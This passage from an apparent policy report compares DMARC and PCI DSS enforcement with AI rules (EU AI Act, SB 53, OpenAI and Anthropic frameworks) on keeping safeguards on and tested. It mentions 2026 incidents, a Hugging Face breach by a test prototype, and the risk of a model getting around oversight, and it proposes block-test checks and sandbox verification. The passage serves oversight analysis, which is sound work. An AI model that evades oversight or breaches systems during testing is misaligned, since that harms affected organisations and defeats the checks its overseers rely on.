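*Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) concludes that the Google and Yahoo rules led more domains to publish a policy but not to enforce it. This is right about the enforcing share, but the number of enforcing domains in EasyDMARC's data still rose by 77%, from 233,249 to 411,935, as DMARC became more common. Some of these domains' owners may have adopted DMARC because of the rules and then gone further than the rules required. Others would probably have enforced a policy anyway, and we can't separate the two groups using these counts.

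In July 2026, Berezin found 90,746 domains with the minimum DMARC policy, which consists only of the version and p=none. They made up more than a third of the domains that published DMARC but did not fully enforce it. These domains are in detection-only mode, but they detect nothing because their policies give no address for reports.

The federal order and the 2024 rules demanded different policies, but the order also applied to organisations under a common authority, and DHS trained them and followed their progress. The comparison therefore doesn't show exactly how much the deadline for p=reject contributed. Still, the enforcing share rose sharply only where enforcement was compulsory, so the deadline is probably part of the explanation.

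#### Current enforcement

Recent counts of DMARC enforcement vary with the domains sampled. Berezin found DMARC on 458,467 of the million most popular domains, and 46.9% of those fully enforced it. In a 2026 study of a smaller group of leading domains, the Internet Society found that 58.1% had a DMARC policy and 64.0% of those enforced it. EasyDMARC reports that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies enforce DMARC.

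Few US government domains still use p=none. dmarcian's *Understanding CISA BOD 25-01 DMARC Requirements for Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace* reports that 62% of 713 government domains use p=reject and follow its recommended practices, 5% use p=none and 14% have no policy. Valimail's *The State of DMARC in 2026* (2026), which includes state and local governments, found that about half enforce a policy, under 6% use p=none and nearly 22% have no valid policy. The federal orders don't bind state and local governments, so these figures can't show whether federal compliance has changed since 2018.

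Even p=reject can protect less than it appears to. Länge and colleagues note that an owner can set a weaker policy for subdomains, which leaves addresses at those subdomains open to forgery. Owners could also apply a policy to only a percentage of messages until May 2026, when a new version of the standard dropped that option, as *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026) reports. The new version instead has a test flag, which owners can set to ask receivers to treat p=quarantine as p=none, according to PowerDMARC's *DMARC RFC 9989, 9990, and 9991 Replace RFC 7489*. Someone who reads only the main setting could therefore wrongly count the domain as enforcing.

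### What the card industry accepts

Companies that handle payment cards have to follow PCI DSS, a security standard backed by the major card brands. Since March 31, 2025, its requirement 6.4.2 has required websites and other public-facing applications to have an automated tool, usually a web application firewall (WAF), that is "actively running" and configured to "either block web-based attacks or generate an alert that is immediately investigated".

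The standard therefore allows a company to leave its WAF in detection-only mode if somebody investigates every alert immediately. On the website in the earlier example, that would take about 16 full-time analysts. Few of the teams in Ponemon's survey could plausibly have done this. Even an immediate investigation begins only after the WAF has let the request through.

Under the standard, assessors check this requirement by examining settings and logs and interviewing staff. These checks should show which mode the WAF is in, and the logs may show how quickly staff investigate. The standard doesn't require assessors to send a test request. It separately requires penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. These tests may find a WAF that fails to block attacks, but companies generally have to do them only once a year or after significant changes.

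### What AI rules require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring that protection stay on. High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Their providers must test them before putting them on the market. But the 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

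Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have different duties. They must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" and carry out "adversarial testing of the model". The Act doesn't specify that a safeguard has to be active in every app and interface, or that tests must use the configuration customers use. A company could test a model with all its classifiers on and still offer an interface without some of them, as long as it could argue that the remaining risk was acceptable.

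California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company applies safeguards against catastrophic risks and uses outside parties to assess them. The company largely decides what to promise, and the law doesn't require it to promise a classifier on every deployment. If it does promise that, leaving one off could break the law. The law also excludes models trained with 10²⁶ or fewer computing operations, even dangerous ones.

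The companies' own frameworks are more specific about safeguards but easier to change. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required safeguards for models with "High" capability "before they are deployed", and also "during development" for those at the higher "Critical" level. An internal group reviewed the evidence that the safeguards worked. Anthropic's 2025 policy required testers to try to defeat the safeguards on its more dangerous models. It also called for the company to document how those models would meet the same standard on partners' platforms that had different safeguards. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

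| Rule | Must a safeguard exist? | Must it be on in every deployment? | Must someone test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, once the duties apply | Not stated, but performance must be consistent | Yes, before sale |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Yes | Not stated | The model, but not each deployment |
| SB 53 | Yes, as the company's framework describes | Only if the framework promises it | The framework must describe outside assessment |
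| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Yes, from High capability | Required before deployment, with no check of each access point | Yes, with internal review |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | Yes, for its more dangerous models | The company must document partners' platforms too | Yes |

#### Internal use and testing

The rules are weakest for models that a company is still testing, although the incidents of 2026 began during testing. The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But it also requires providers of the most capable models to address systemic risks from "development", so the boundary isn't entirely clear. The prototype behind most of the activity in the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release and may have been outside the Act.

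SB 53 covers internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send summaries of its assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall well below those thresholds. Giving an outside company a model mainly to evaluate it, as Anthropic did in the tests with Irregular, also doesn't count as deployment under SB 53.

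OpenAI's 2025 framework did not require a model at the High level to have its deployment safeguards in place until release. Running a hacking test without them before then could therefore comply with the framework.

#### Who may check

The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can demand access through an API or other technical means. For many high-risk systems in the EU, the provider carries out the required assessment itself, though national authorities can investigate later. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. The law protects employees who report certain dangers, but it creates no routine inspections and doesn't require an independent audit. Outside investigators such as METR otherwise depend on what a company agrees to show them.

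A safeguard may be on in a model's API but missing from an app, or the reverse, so an official who tested only one could miss the gap. Companies could make checking easier by agreeing on a harmless test message that the safeguards at every access point must block, similar to the EICAR file used to test antivirus software. Blocking the message would prove that the safeguard was on and checking requests at that access point, but not that it could recognise real danger.

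For a hacking test with the classifiers off, the equivalent check would be a harmless attempt to connect to the internet. The hacking test would start only after the sandbox had blocked the connection and the monitor had alerted a person.
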